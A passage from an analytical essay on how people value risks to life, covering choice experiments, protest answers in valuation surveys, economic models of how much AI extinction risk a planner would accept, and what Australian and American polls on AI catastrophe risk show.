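In April 2020, the Dutch government was deciding how to relax its first COVID-19 lockdown. For *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter ran a choice experiment with about 1,000 Dutch adults the morning after a press conference that almost half the country had watched. Each participant made nine choices, each between two strategies for relaxing the lockdown. The strategies differed in deaths (from 8,000 to 18,500), lasting injuries, mental illness, children's schooling, household incomes, taxes and pressure on hospitals. Participants knew that policymakers would see the results.

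The average participant treated one death as equivalent to 18 children falling permanently behind at school, or 77 households losing more than 15% of their income for over three years. They also treated 10,000 deaths as equivalent to a one-off tax of €2,912 on each of the country's eight million or so households:

€2,912 × 8,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = about €2.3 million per death

That is close to the €2.61 million that the Dutch road authority uses. Chorus and colleagues conclude that most people were willing to trade deaths against other effects. But respondents had to pick one of the two strategies, and anyone who objected to the comparison could only quit. About 10% of those who started did not produce a usable survey, and we don't know how many of them quit for moral reasons.

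Participants also differed widely around the averages. Chorus and colleagues used a latent-class model to sort them into three groups. The estimated weights for deaths and taxes imply a value of about €7.7 million per death for the largest group (51% of the sample) and €3.5 million for another (29%). The remaining 20% gave deaths no statistically detectable weight, and older people were overrepresented in this group despite their greater risk from the virus.

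None of these groups placed an infinite value on a death, but the model could not have produced one that did, because it gives every group a finite weight for each effect. A participant who always chose fewer deaths would only raise the estimated value for her group. The number of participants who always chose fewer deaths would measure refusal better, but the published estimates don't include it.

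Chorus and colleagues also looked for discomfort with taboo trade-offs. They added a penalty, t, to any strategy that had both more deaths and lower taxes than its rival. If the two strategies were otherwise equally attractive, the share of people choosing the taboo one would be

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

For 54% of the sample, t was −0.42, which would reduce the share from 50% to 40%. For another 21%, t was −1.44, which would reduce the share to 19%. So about three-quarters of the sample seemed averse to the trade, although a large enough benefit would outweigh even the stronger penalty.

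For the remaining 25%, t was +2.35, which would mean they liked the combination of lower taxes and more deaths. This is hard to believe, especially since the same group had the strongest direct dislike of deaths. The two estimates may largely cancel out. Chorus and colleagues warn that the model could not reliably separate the penalty from people's ordinary views of deaths and taxes. When they used simpler models that avoid this problem but fit the data less well, only about 10% of the sample showed an aversion. The experiment therefore leaves the prevalence of taboo aversion very uncertain.

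### New terms and second answers

People may still protest when a survey doesn't ask them directly about price. In *Do protest responses to a contingent valuation question and a choice experiment differ?*, Meyerhoff and Liebe (2008) used both methods in a survey about forest biodiversity in two regions of Germany and found no clear pattern of differences in protest. This makes sense because a choice card still includes a cost, and someone who thinks the state should pay for forests will object to paying in either format.

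Changing the payment method addresses objections to how the money is collected. Atkinson and colleagues describe a study in which Morrison and colleagues asked protesters whether they would support a programme if someone found an acceptable way to collect the money. The researchers counted those who agreed and could afford the cost as supporters. This can identify people who object only to the form of payment. But agreeing to an unspecified, acceptable method doesn't commit people to any particular payment, and some of them might object to every actual one.

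Repeated questions also test whether refusals hold. In *Does “No” mean “No”?*, Dziegielewska and Mendelsohn (2007) asked Poles whether they would pay a one-off tax to reduce the damage from air pollution. Respondents read that dirty air caused about 15,000 deaths a year in Poland, and that halving pollution would reduce this to 7,500. They also valued other benefits separately, including clearer views and less damage to buildings and crops. The researchers counted respondents as protesters only if they rejected every price, then answered zero to every open-ended question, and expressed a protest belief.

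By this strict definition, 27% of the sample were protesters. Their refusals were consistent, but probably had little to do with the value of life, because they wouldn't pay for clean monuments either. The definition would also miss some moral refusers, such as a woman who refused to put a price on deaths but offered 20 zloty to protect historic buildings.

Adjusting for protesters more than tripled the estimated willingness to pay. Removing 27% of the sample, all of whom bid zero, would raise the average by only about 37% (1 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.37). The rest of the increase presumably comes from the statistical model, so it isn't evidence that the protesters valued clean air three times as much as their neighbours.

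Dziegielewska and Mendelsohn gave everyone several chances to answer but didn't try to change anyone's mind. Atkinson and colleagues did try, with some success, in the written appeals described earlier. In their water supply survey, they compared the same people's answers with and without the appeal, while in their wildlife survey they compared people who read the appeal with others who didn't. The wildlife result is more convincing because nobody had to take back an earlier refusal. Atkinson and colleagues also report that an appeal in a 1984 survey on American water quality made little difference, but one in a Swedish survey on power cuts reduced the share of zeros.

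Szabó (2011), in *Reducing protest responses by deliberative monetary valuation*, presents evidence that group discussion can reduce protest answers from people who rank one good above all others and from people who had not formed a view before the interview. Discussion gives people time to form a view, but it also exposes them to others who may disapprove of a refusal.

### Spending more to avoid a price

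Surveys can't show whether people would make sacrifices to avoid a trade-off. Some evidence comes from purchases for weddings and funerals. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues (2016) found that people buying things that symbolise love chose expensive, high-quality items over cheaper ones that they found equally appealing. They also searched less for lower prices and were less willing to negotiate. People were more likely to weigh costs against benefits when the decision didn't involve both money and a loved one.

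A widower might pay $1,000 more for a coffin rather than ask the undertaker for a discount. He is reluctant enough to give up that money, but he would presumably ask if paying full price meant losing his house. People who are reluctant to bargain over safety might likewise spend more on it than they would after a careful calculation. In a willingness-to-pay survey, though, the same reluctance could lead them to answer zero.

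People who say they would never trade life for money will cross a busy road to collect $1,000, which seems to contradict what they say. Baron and Leshner mention this objection, but they don't think the behaviour shows that people's stated values are insincere. People may regret their choices once they notice the conflict, and may want the government to follow their considered values instead of their habits.

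### Changed minds or obliging answers?

People who give way under questioning may have realised that they overstated their position, or they may just want to be helpful or end the interview. In Baron and Leshner's third experiment, people abandoned 40% of their absolute answers after thinking of an exception, but only 5% when they couldn't think of one. This suggests the exceptions persuaded them. However, people who wanted to be helpful would also try harder to find an exception, which could also explain the difference.

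Some evidence suggests that simple social pressure does not explain why people changed their answers. Half of the students in the first experiment knew the interviewer personally, and their answers did not differ from those of other students at the same university. In the later experiments, participants answered online, without an interviewer. But the instructions still told people which answer to reconsider and which way to change it. Poliquin's results also count against the view that people had overstated their values. If they had, they should have given up their refusals about as often when the form offered them another chance to say "never", but they rarely did.

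Researchers could learn more by challenging both those who refuse the trade and those who accept it. They could ask 100 refusers to imagine benefits that would justify the harm, and 100 accepters to imagine how they might come to regret the trade. If 15 refusers and two accepters changed their answers, the refusals would look less carefully considered than the acceptances. If 15 people in each group did, the test would mostly show how easily people change their answers. A second interview a week later, with a different interviewer, would help show which refusers had really changed their minds, because those who had only been obliging the first interviewer should go back to refusing.

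A refusal may also hold for reasons other than a settled conviction. In Baron and Leshner's final experiment, people who had just declared their protected values accepted 18% of the actions that would violate them, compared with 36% among those who rated the actions first. The declaration may have reminded people of a principle they cared about or made them reluctant to contradict themselves.

Even when someone who refused a trade sincerely changes their mind, this shows only that some benefit would be enough. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", but add that someone who gives way may still demand a very large benefit. An analyst who persuades refusers to reconsider still has to find out how large a benefit they would want.

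## Can it be rational to say that no benefit is enough?

Some people who refuse every benefit offered might require one larger than any that exists. There are three main arguments for refusing. Money may do too little for a person to make up for a large risk, she may rank safety above everything money can buy, or a payment for risk may be unfair to whoever dies. These arguments justify different refusals, and they do surprisingly little to justify refusing a personal risk of 1 in 10,000 whatever the payment.

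### When money can't do enough

A fortune can improve a person's life only so much, and it is no use to her if she is dead. Jones-Lee (1974), in *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury*, showed what follows. Let death have a value of 0, her present life a value of u, and the best life that any compensation could buy a value of U. If she faces no risk now and accepts a probability p of dying, she gets the better life with probability 1 − p. So even the best possible compensation is enough only if

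(1 − p) × U ≥ u, which means p ≤ 1 − u/U

Above that limit she should turn down every offer, although she places a finite value on her life.

For example, Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) sets the value of a year of life at 7 − 1/c in some of its calculations, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of what it is today. Today c is 1, so a year of life is worth six years of consumption, which roughly matches official American figures of $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. However rich she becomes, the value never exceeds 7, so the limit on the risk of death she would accept is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

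Below the limit, this is what she would need in return for a single risk of death:

| Risk of death | Consumption needed, as a multiple of today's | Extra money a year, for life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0006 | $24 |
| 1% | 1.065 | $2,600 |
| 5% | 1.46 | $18,500 |
| 10% | 3 | $80,000 |
| 14% | 43 | $1.7 million |
| 15% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The ceiling can explain why someone would refuse a 15% risk of death for any amount of money, but not why she would refuse the risks in a typical mortality survey. An extra $24 a year should be enough for her to accept a risk of 1 in 10,000.

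The exception is someone who is extremely rich. On this curve, the limit for a person with consumption c is 1/(7c), because the closer she is to the ceiling, the less she can gain from consuming more. She would need to consume about $57 million a year before it made sense to refuse a 1 in 10,000 risk no matter how much she was offered. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American could be compensated for a risk of up to 29%.

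The same person can also accept a risk many times and then sensibly refuse it. Suppose she takes a 1% risk of death, survives, and receives just enough money to make the risk worthwhile. She could do this 15 times, but the sixteenth time she would be so close to the ceiling that no payment could make up for another 1% risk.

We can't easily establish whether there is a ceiling, because nobody has observed how much people value lives with hundreds of times today's consumption. If the value of a year were 6 + log c instead, it would rise without limit, but more and more slowly. A person with that curve should accept a coin flip between death and 403 times her present consumption. This curve and the one with a ceiling imply nearly the same compensation for a risk of 1 in 10,000, so we can't tell which is right from a survey about small risks.

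### Putting safety first

A person with lexicographic preferences ranks her options the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by later letters only to break ties. She compares options on safety first and considers money only if they are equally safe. Unlike someone near a ceiling, she would refuse a risk of one in a trillion as firmly as a risk of one in ten.

These preferences are consistent in an important sense. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C, so nobody can lead her round in a circle of trades and charge her a dollar at each step. But they break the continuity axiom, which is one of the assumptions behind standard expected utility theory. The axiom says that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is a probability p, greater than 0 and less than 1, for which she is indifferent between

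B for certain, and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p

Suppose a person can either keep her present life (B) or take a gamble that gives her present life plus $1 million (A) with probability p and death (C) otherwise. Most people would take the gamble if p were close enough to 1. A person who puts safety first would refuse it even at 99.9999999% and accept it only at exactly 100%.

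Breaking this axiom isn't obviously irrational. The bigger problem is that hardly anyone lives this way. People accept small risks for small benefits when they drive across town to a cheaper supermarket or eat oysters. Someone with truly lexicographic preferences would consider money only when two options carried exactly the same risk, which almost never happens. She would have to choose her job, her flat and her food entirely on safety. Many of the people with protected values in Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment didn't choose lexicographically either.

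Her defenders might say that she puts safety first only when the risk falls on other people. Then she may eat as many oysters as she likes, but she may not take a factory's money for letting its fumes reach her neighbours. This is close to the rules about actions that Baron and Spranca describe, and it fits ordinary morality better than a rule about all risks. But it would still forbid her to drive to the supermarket, because driving endangers pedestrians. She might reply that nearly everyone gains from a system in which people impose small risks on each other, whereas only the owners gain from the factory. If so, she is objecting to how the benefits are distributed, and an offer that shared the profits fairly could change her answer.

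Alternatively, she might put safety first only above a threshold, such as a risk of 1 in 100,000, and bargain like anyone else below it. This rule would let her accept everyday risks, but it is easy to exploit. A company that wants to add a risk of 1 in 10,000 could propose 20 separate projects that each add 1 in 200,000. To prevent this, she would have to apply the threshold to her total risk over a year or a lifetime. Ordinary driving might then be enough to reach the threshold, and she would be back to refusing tiny risks.

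A threshold also makes her price jump. She might want $50 to accept a risk just below the threshold and refuse any sum for one just above it, although the two risks are almost identical. In the ceiling model, the price rises steeply but without a jump. A jump isn't a contradiction, but she would need to explain why the threshold is at that level.

### When somebody is certain to die

In the other two arguments, one person decides about a risk for herself. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, considers risk from the point of view of a government that knows someone will die.

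He starts from a common test in cost-benefit analysis, which approves a project if the people who gain from it can fully compensate the people who lose. If the project kills someone, no sum can compensate her, because the dead cannot use money. Her loss, measured in money, is therefore infinite. The economist E. J. Mishan tried to avoid this result by asking everyone, before the project began, how much money they would want for accepting the risk.

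Suppose a project will kill exactly one of a town's 10,000 residents, and each resident would accept $1,000 for the risk. By Mishan's method the death costs $10 million, so the project passes if its benefits are worth $15 million. Now suppose the victim's name comes out the day before work starts. She refuses every offer, so the project fails however large its benefits are, even though the project and the death are the same as before.

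Broome argues that not knowing who will die shouldn't make the death cheap, and gives several examples:

- A computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. If the government opens the box, it must reject the project, so it leaves the box shut and goes ahead.
- A government plans to close the only treatment centre for a rare and fatal disease. It knows who has the disease, but hasn't told them, so they will accept a small payment for the risk.
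- One project will kill a known person and another will kill a thousand unknown people. Mishan's method prefers the second.
- People ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million and ask for nothing in return. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and record no cost.

Broome says that in each case people accept the payment only because they don't know what will happen to them. The government doesn't know who will die either, but it knows that someone will and that no payment would be enough for that person. Broome concludes that we should value a project by its actual effects (*ex post*), not by what people would accept before they know those effects (*ex ante*).

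Broome denies that life has infinite value, though his argument may seem to support infinite bids. He thinks it would be wrong to reject a project because it will kill one person if it also spares millions great suffering. Perhaps no number of roses could compensate you for a day of rain, but that would be because roses are a poor measure of a dry day's value, not because its value is infinite. The compensation test can show that a project is good if nobody loses, but it can't show that a project is bad because somebody does. So even if a respondent truthfully says that no sum would be enough, it doesn't follow that the project should stop.

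Broome's later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, argues that the harm of a risk of death is proportional to its probability, so a 10% risk is ten times as bad as a 1% risk. In the example with the ceiling, however, the compensation for the 10% risk is about 31 times as large ($80,000 against $2,600). On this view, the infinite price above 14% mostly reflects the fact that money is worth less to someone who is less likely to live to spend it.

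Three replies to Broome followed in 1979, by Jones-Lee (in *Trying to value a life*), by Alan Williams, and by James Buchanan and Roger Faith. The basic case for pricing risks in advance is that people must decide before they know how things will turn out. A homeowner who buys fire insurance usually ends up poorer than if she hadn't, but she wasn't foolish to buy it. If all 10,000 residents understand the odds and want the project, a government that rejects it overrules them all.

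A supporter of this view can still agree with Broome about the sealed box and the treatment centre. If residents would open the box given the chance, they haven't really agreed to leave it shut, and a government that hides a diagnosis is deceiving its patients. Broome's further claim, that it hardly matters whether anyone could remove the ignorance, is less convincing. If nobody can find out who will die, the residents aren't being deceived, and each may reasonably prefer a good chance of a better life.

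His argument is also weaker when it isn't certain that anyone will die. If each of the 10,000 residents faces an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that they all survive. The government then can't say that someone will die and that only the person's identity is unknown.

### How much extinction risk would a planner accept?

A gamble with human extinction differs from Broome's town because either everyone dies or nobody does. No one dies for the benefit of surviving neighbours, so Broome's objection about unfairness between victims and survivors largely disappears. The limit in the ceiling model still applies, however, and economists have used similar models to calculate how much risk from AI would be worth taking.

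In Jones's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a 1% risk of death is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the first year is worth it. A 2% risk would be as bad as losing 12%, which is more than the 10% gain, so society should never start.

As people grow richer, they have more to lose and get less from each extra dollar. Society should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels the 10% gain. How soon that happens depends on γ, Jones's symbol for the curvature of utility. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable if γ is 1 and a quarter as valuable if γ is 2.

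If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

In a second model, the whole risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. Jones compares welfare with and without AI to find the highest risk worth taking:

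highest tolerable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI, if everyone survives)

This is the formula 1 − u/U again, with u and U now covering all the years ahead. The results depend heavily on curvature and on what AI provides:

| Curvature (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
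| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row uses the curve 7 − 1/c. If we discount future years as Jones does, total welfare comes to 325 without AI and 350 with unlimited consumption, and 1 − 325/350 is 7.1%. This is half the 14% in the earlier example because Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, so people would become much richer anyway and have less reason to gamble on it.

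The last column shows how much the answer depends on the kind of benefit. The benefit from extra consumption soon approaches the ceiling, but the benefit from extra years of life doesn't, and halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Someone who says that no amount of wealth would justify a 10% risk of extinction could consistently accept that risk for a cure for ageing.

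The values in the table also depend on the assumption that one planner's attitude to risk can represent everyone's. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. In these models, two people with γ values of 1 and 3 can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

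Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much lower limit. P(doom) is the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. In their preferred case, the curvature is 1.5, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction is then 0.28%. With a curvature of 2, it falls to about 1 in 87,000. Jones's limits for the same curvature are between 4.9% and 7.1% unless AI also lengthens lives.

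Curvature can't explain this gap, and differences in growth and discounting explain little of it. Most of it comes from differences in the value of life today. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth $250,000 for the average American. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which life is no better than death. Their results imply that we now consume 47,000 times that level, which puts us extremely close to the ceiling. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for Jones's average American, and with a curvature of 2 it would be worth almost $1.9 billion.

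If we keep Growiec and Prettner's preferred growth, discounting and curvature but use Jones's value for a year of life, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. So their result gives good reason to reject a 1% risk only if we accept that a year of life is worth far more than governments assume. They rightly urge caution in using their figures, partly because nobody knows whether one curve can describe both how people spread spending over time and how they feel about extinction.

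### From $10 million a life to $100,000 a person

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will build advanced AI, and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Jones multiplies this by the risk:

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, about $85,000. It is more plausible than it sounds because people would be paying to protect 40 or more years of life. Jones says that spending 5 to 10% of income each year could be appropriate if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years.

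The right amount also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, safety measures could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and a year's output would buy half of that reduction. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output each year for ten years. But if the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it, society should spend nothing, which is the result in a third of his simulations.

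Multiplying $10 million by 1% to get $100,000 assumes that a rate estimated from tiny risks still holds at 1%. It nearly does on the curve 7 − 1/c. Someone with that curve who consumes $40,000 a year would give up about $2,300 a year to avoid a 1% risk, or $91,000 over 40 years, and would want about $103,000 over the same period to accept it.

At 50%, the same multiplication gives $5 million, but she would pay only $1.2 million over 40 years to avoid that risk, because she has little more to give. No sum would persuade her to accept it. The $100,000 is therefore a reasonable guide to what people might pay to avoid a small risk, but it can't be used to work out the largest risk they would tolerate.

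### Is extinction worse than everyone dying?

These calculations treat a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits. A population can recover from losing a tenth of its members, but not from extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who care about their children and grandchildren can partly make up for their own deaths by having descendants, but extinction would kill the descendants too.

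Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether society values extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and finds that governments spend as if preventing it were worth much less. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to cut by 1.2 in 100,000 the chance that an asteroid would wipe out its population over ten years. That is about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's calculations. Chevalier recognises that this is weak evidence about what people want. Countries may rely on each other to pay, and voters may not understand such small probabilities.

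Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the limit. When Jones discounts the future less, the highest tolerable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway and extinction would deprive them of all that wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because longer lives would benefit every later generation. Growiec and Prettner's limit falls from 0.28% to 0.08% when they lower the discount rate from 3% to 0.2%.

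Their usual discount rate of 3% gives the distant future so little weight that the planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity in return for faster growth, provided extinction came at least 196 years after AI took control. Many people would reject this trade. Because the outcome is certain, they could do so without being averse to risk, by caring more about the people who would otherwise be alive in 200 years.

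A concern for future people can also justify refusing a 1% risk without an infinite value or a ban on trade-offs. Suppose a woman values her own life at 6, or at most 7 with AI, and also gives a value of F to a human future that AI could destroy but not improve. The highest risk she should accept is then

1 − (6 + F) ÷ (7 + F) = 1 ÷ (7 + F)

If F is 93, or about 16 times the value of her present life, the limit is 1%. She could accept a 1% risk to her own life for an extra $2,600 a year and still refuse any extinction risk above 1%, whatever AI offered her. Her refusal depends on believing that humanity would do just as well without AI. If AI would improve future lives as much as her own, the limit returns to 14%.

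## What do surveys show about refusing the risk of an AI catastrophe?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that about half of the 933 Australians questioned in 2025 for the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and lengthening lives by 20 years, a far more generous offer than $2,600 a year. It also reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, and that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

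The refusals are hard to interpret without the question's wording. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) mentions a technical report dated 26 November 2025, but neither that page nor Noetel's article gives the wording, the possible answers or the definition of a catastrophe. They also don't report how many people skipped the question or whether respondents could choose "no risk at all".

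How the survey defined a catastrophe and how it asked the question could matter a lot. A 1% risk of catastrophe gives each person a 1% risk of dying if a catastrophe means that everyone dies, but only about 0.1% if it means that a tenth of humanity does. Noetel writes that half would refuse "even" a 1% risk, which suggests that people may have picked the highest risk they would accept from a list. If the list began 0%, 1%, 5%, every refuser must have picked zero, although some might have accepted 0.1% if it had been listed. If people instead answered yes or no to a single offer, we know only that those who refused disliked that offer.

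### The bargain in years of life

Suppose a catastrophe means that everyone dies at once, and consider a woman who can expect to live another 40 years. A 1% risk of death costs her 0.4 years on average, and she gains 20 years if she survives:

without the bargain: 40 years

with the bargain: 0.99 × (40 + 20) = 59.4 years

If she cares only about how long she will live, she should accept, even if she is indifferent to climate change. She should also accept much larger risks. The two options become equally good when

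(1 − p) × 60 = 40, which gives p = 1/3

This is Jones-Lee's limit, but measured in years of life instead of satisfaction. It varies with age, but the bargain is worthwhile at every age. A 20-year-old with 63 years left should accept a risk of up to 24%, and an 85-year-old with six years left should accept up to 77%.

She might object that the extra years are far away and come when she is old. If she discounts the future by 3% a year, her limit falls from 33% to about 16%. For a 1% risk to be too much, she would have to discount the future by about 12% a year, which would make a year of life 40 years from now matter to her about 1% as much as this year. Even if the extra years were miserable, a 1% risk would be worth taking if each were worth more than about 2% of an ordinary year.

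The 1% risk in the survey might also have been yearly, which is far more dangerous than a single 1% risk. Even then, she would live about 45 more years on average, five more than without AI.

A selfish person should support the ten-year delay too, if AI would bring the same 20 years whenever it came. Without the delay she can expect 0.95 × 60 = 57 years. With it, she lives through the ten years of waiting and then faces the smaller risk:

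10 + 0.995 × 50 = 59.75 years

This leaves out the chance that she dies of something else while she waits, but that chance is small for someone with 40 years left. So the 80% who supported the delay may simply have been acting in their own interest.

Noetel adds that even 50-year delays had majority support, which is harder to explain this way. The woman would die before AI arrived, so she would get 40 years instead of 57. If she supported the delay despite believing in the benefits, she must have been thinking of other people, or have disliked a 5% risk far more than its effect on her expected years of life would explain. But if the question about delay didn't mention any benefits, she may have been comparing 40 years without AI to 38 years with it (0.95 × 40), in which case waiting 50 years would be in her own interest.

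### What would a refuser have to believe?

Self-interest can't explain why someone refuses a 1% risk for 20 more years of life if she takes the offer at face value. There are several other explanations, and the same arithmetic shows what each of them requires:

| What she may have in mind | When it justifies refusing the 1% risk |
|---|---|
| Other people alive today | Everyone shares the risk but only some people get the benefits |
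| Future people | She values humanity's future at more than 1,940 years of her own life |
| Doubt about the benefits | She thinks there is less than about a 2% chance of getting them |
| Distrust of the stated risk | She thinks the true risk is more than 33% |
| A protected value | Whatever the numbers are |
| Insensitivity to the size of the risk | It doesn't: she reacted to the word "catastrophe" and ignored the 1% |

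Concern for other living people does little to justify a refusal. If everyone alive shares the risk and the benefits, a generous person has the same reason to accept as a selfish one, because others gain as much as she does. But a generous person has a reason to refuse if she expects that only people in rich countries, or people who own shares in AI companies, will live longer.

Concern for future people is a better reason to refuse. If AI could destroy humanity's future but not improve it, as in the earlier example, the woman's limit falls to 1% when that future is worth 1,940 years of her own life to her, because 20 ÷ (60 + 1,940) = 1%. That is about 49 times the rest of her life, and many people would say that the survival of humanity matters more than that. However, if she also cares equally about everyone alive today, her limit falls to 1% only if the future is worth 1,940 years for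 each of them, because each of them would gain 20 years. Solving climate change would presumably improve the future too, which makes it harder to justify refusing out of concern for future people.

Doubt about the benefits and distrust of the stated risk both have to be extreme to justify refusal alone, but they don't have to be extreme together. Someone might think that the true risk is 5% and that there is a one in ten chance of the extra 20 years. She can then expect

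0.95 × (40 + 2) = 39.9 years

which is slightly worse than the 40 she already has. Nothing in this requires a taboo or a dislike of trade-offs. She has heard a salesman's offer and marked it down.

Doubts like these are common in Australia. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found in a survey of 2,010 people that 46% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The campaign wants stricter rules, and its summary also attributes this view to "most" people, although 46% is not a majority. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 65% of 3,543 people surveyed by text message held the view in its title, but they had to choose between more problems and fewer. In SARA, only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

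So there were enough doubters to account for every refusal, but they may not be the people who refused. SARA's researchers could check this for trust, because they asked the same people about trust and about the risk. For example, if 20% of the people who trust technology companies refused the risk and 59% of everyone else did, the overall share would be about 50%, and distrust would look like an important cause. If about half of each group refused, distrust would look much less important. Noetel's article doesn't make this comparison.

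A protected value and insensitivity to the size of a risk are harder to detect. Detecting them requires knowing how answers change with the risk, and Noetel reports only one level of risk for this bargain. At 1%, a respondent who would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk gives the same answer as one who would accept 0.9%, or one who wasn't paying attention to the number. The question about delay mentions two levels but combines them with a ten-year wait, so support for the delay doesn't show how people would respond to either level alone.

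The bargain also combines two largely unrelated benefits. A respondent may not want to live to 105, or may think that we can solve climate change without AI. In the second case, she is being asked to accept a risk for something she expects to get anyway.

### What the aviation answer means

The answers about flying seem to set a much stricter limit than 1%. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, so a 1% risk equals the risk from taking 300,000 flights, or one a day for about 820 years. Yet if 94% of the sample demanded the safety of an airliner and 50% refused the 1% risk, at least 44% demanded that safety without refusing the 1% risk.

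These people needn't have contradicted themselves, because someone can expect an ordinary chatbot to be as safe as a plane and still gamble on a technology that would add 20 years to everyone's life. Some of them may have answered "don't know" to the gamble. But for a large part of the sample, the wish for AI to be as safe as flying can't be a limit that no benefit could move.

Respondents probably didn't have a number in mind. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, mentions a different aviation standard, a failure rate of one in a billion. Noetel's figure is for deaths per flight, so the two aren't directly comparable, but few passengers would know either. "As safe as flying" conveys that something should be very safe, but it is a poor basis for choosing between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

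Noetel compares the public's answer with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. His article gives the inputs but not the calculation. Commercial flying kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. This matches the five Dreamliner crashes a day he describes, with about 330 people on each plane.

The forecasts he cites put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. To turn 2% into deaths per year, we have to assume how many people a catastrophe would kill. With eight billion people and 75 years, the possibilities include:

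| What the 2% chance consists of | Expected deaths a year | Compared with flying |
|---|---|---|
| 2% that a tenth of humanity dies | 213,000 | 1,400 times |
| 2% that everyone dies | 2.1 million | 14,000 times |
| 1.6% that a tenth dies and 0.4% that everyone dies | 597,000 | 4,000 times |

The last row reproduces Noetel's figure, though other assumptions could also produce it. If the chance is 12% and a quarter of that is the chance that everyone dies, the same method gives about 28,000 times, close to the 30,000 he reports for AI experts.

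The multiple is less precise than it sounds because it compares a count of people who died in crashes with an average over forecasts, most of which predict that the catastrophe won't happen. Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but the forecasts cover the rest of the century and don't show how much of the risk falls in any one year.

The same risk also looks different when expressed per person. If 600,000 of eight billion people die each year, each person's risk is about 1 in 13,000. That is slightly smaller than the 1 in 10,000 that economists routinely ask people to price, and at the EPA's value of a statistical life it would be worth about $800 a year to avoid. A respondent might refuse the risk when it is described as five crashing airliners, but put a price on it when it is shown as one coloured square among 13,000. We can't tell from SARA which description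 brings her closer to her considered view. The airliners may frighten her, while the square doesn't show that everyone might die together.

Noetel also concludes that even the lowest expert estimates far exceed what the public will tolerate. The survey gives this some support. If half the sample refuses a 1% risk, the median respondent's limit is about 1%, and 2% is above it. But the other half didn't refuse 1%, and Noetel doesn't report how many would refuse 2%. The median also depends on how analysts treat protest answers. If an analyst deleted a fifth of the refusers as protesters, refusers would fall from 50% to about 44% of the remaining sample, and the median respondent would no longer refuse 1%.

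### Polls that offer nothing in return

Most polls about AI ask people how worried they are or how fast development should go. They don't present a trade between risk and benefits, so respondents have to imagine what they would give up if development went slower.

The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a poll for the news outlet Politico. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's total for the three groups, 63%.

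In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. So at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but didn't ask for a pause. Some may think that a pause wouldn't work, or that other countries would carry on. Others may judge that the risk is worth taking, which half of SARA's respondents would not do.

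Overall, 22% of respondents didn't know, compared with only 16% on the right and 13% on the left among people who had voted for one of the two main candidates in 2024. People who hadn't voted for either must therefore have been unsure much more often. A simpler explanation is that they don't follow politics, though their uncertainty could also be the moral reluctance that economists worry about when people decline to answer.

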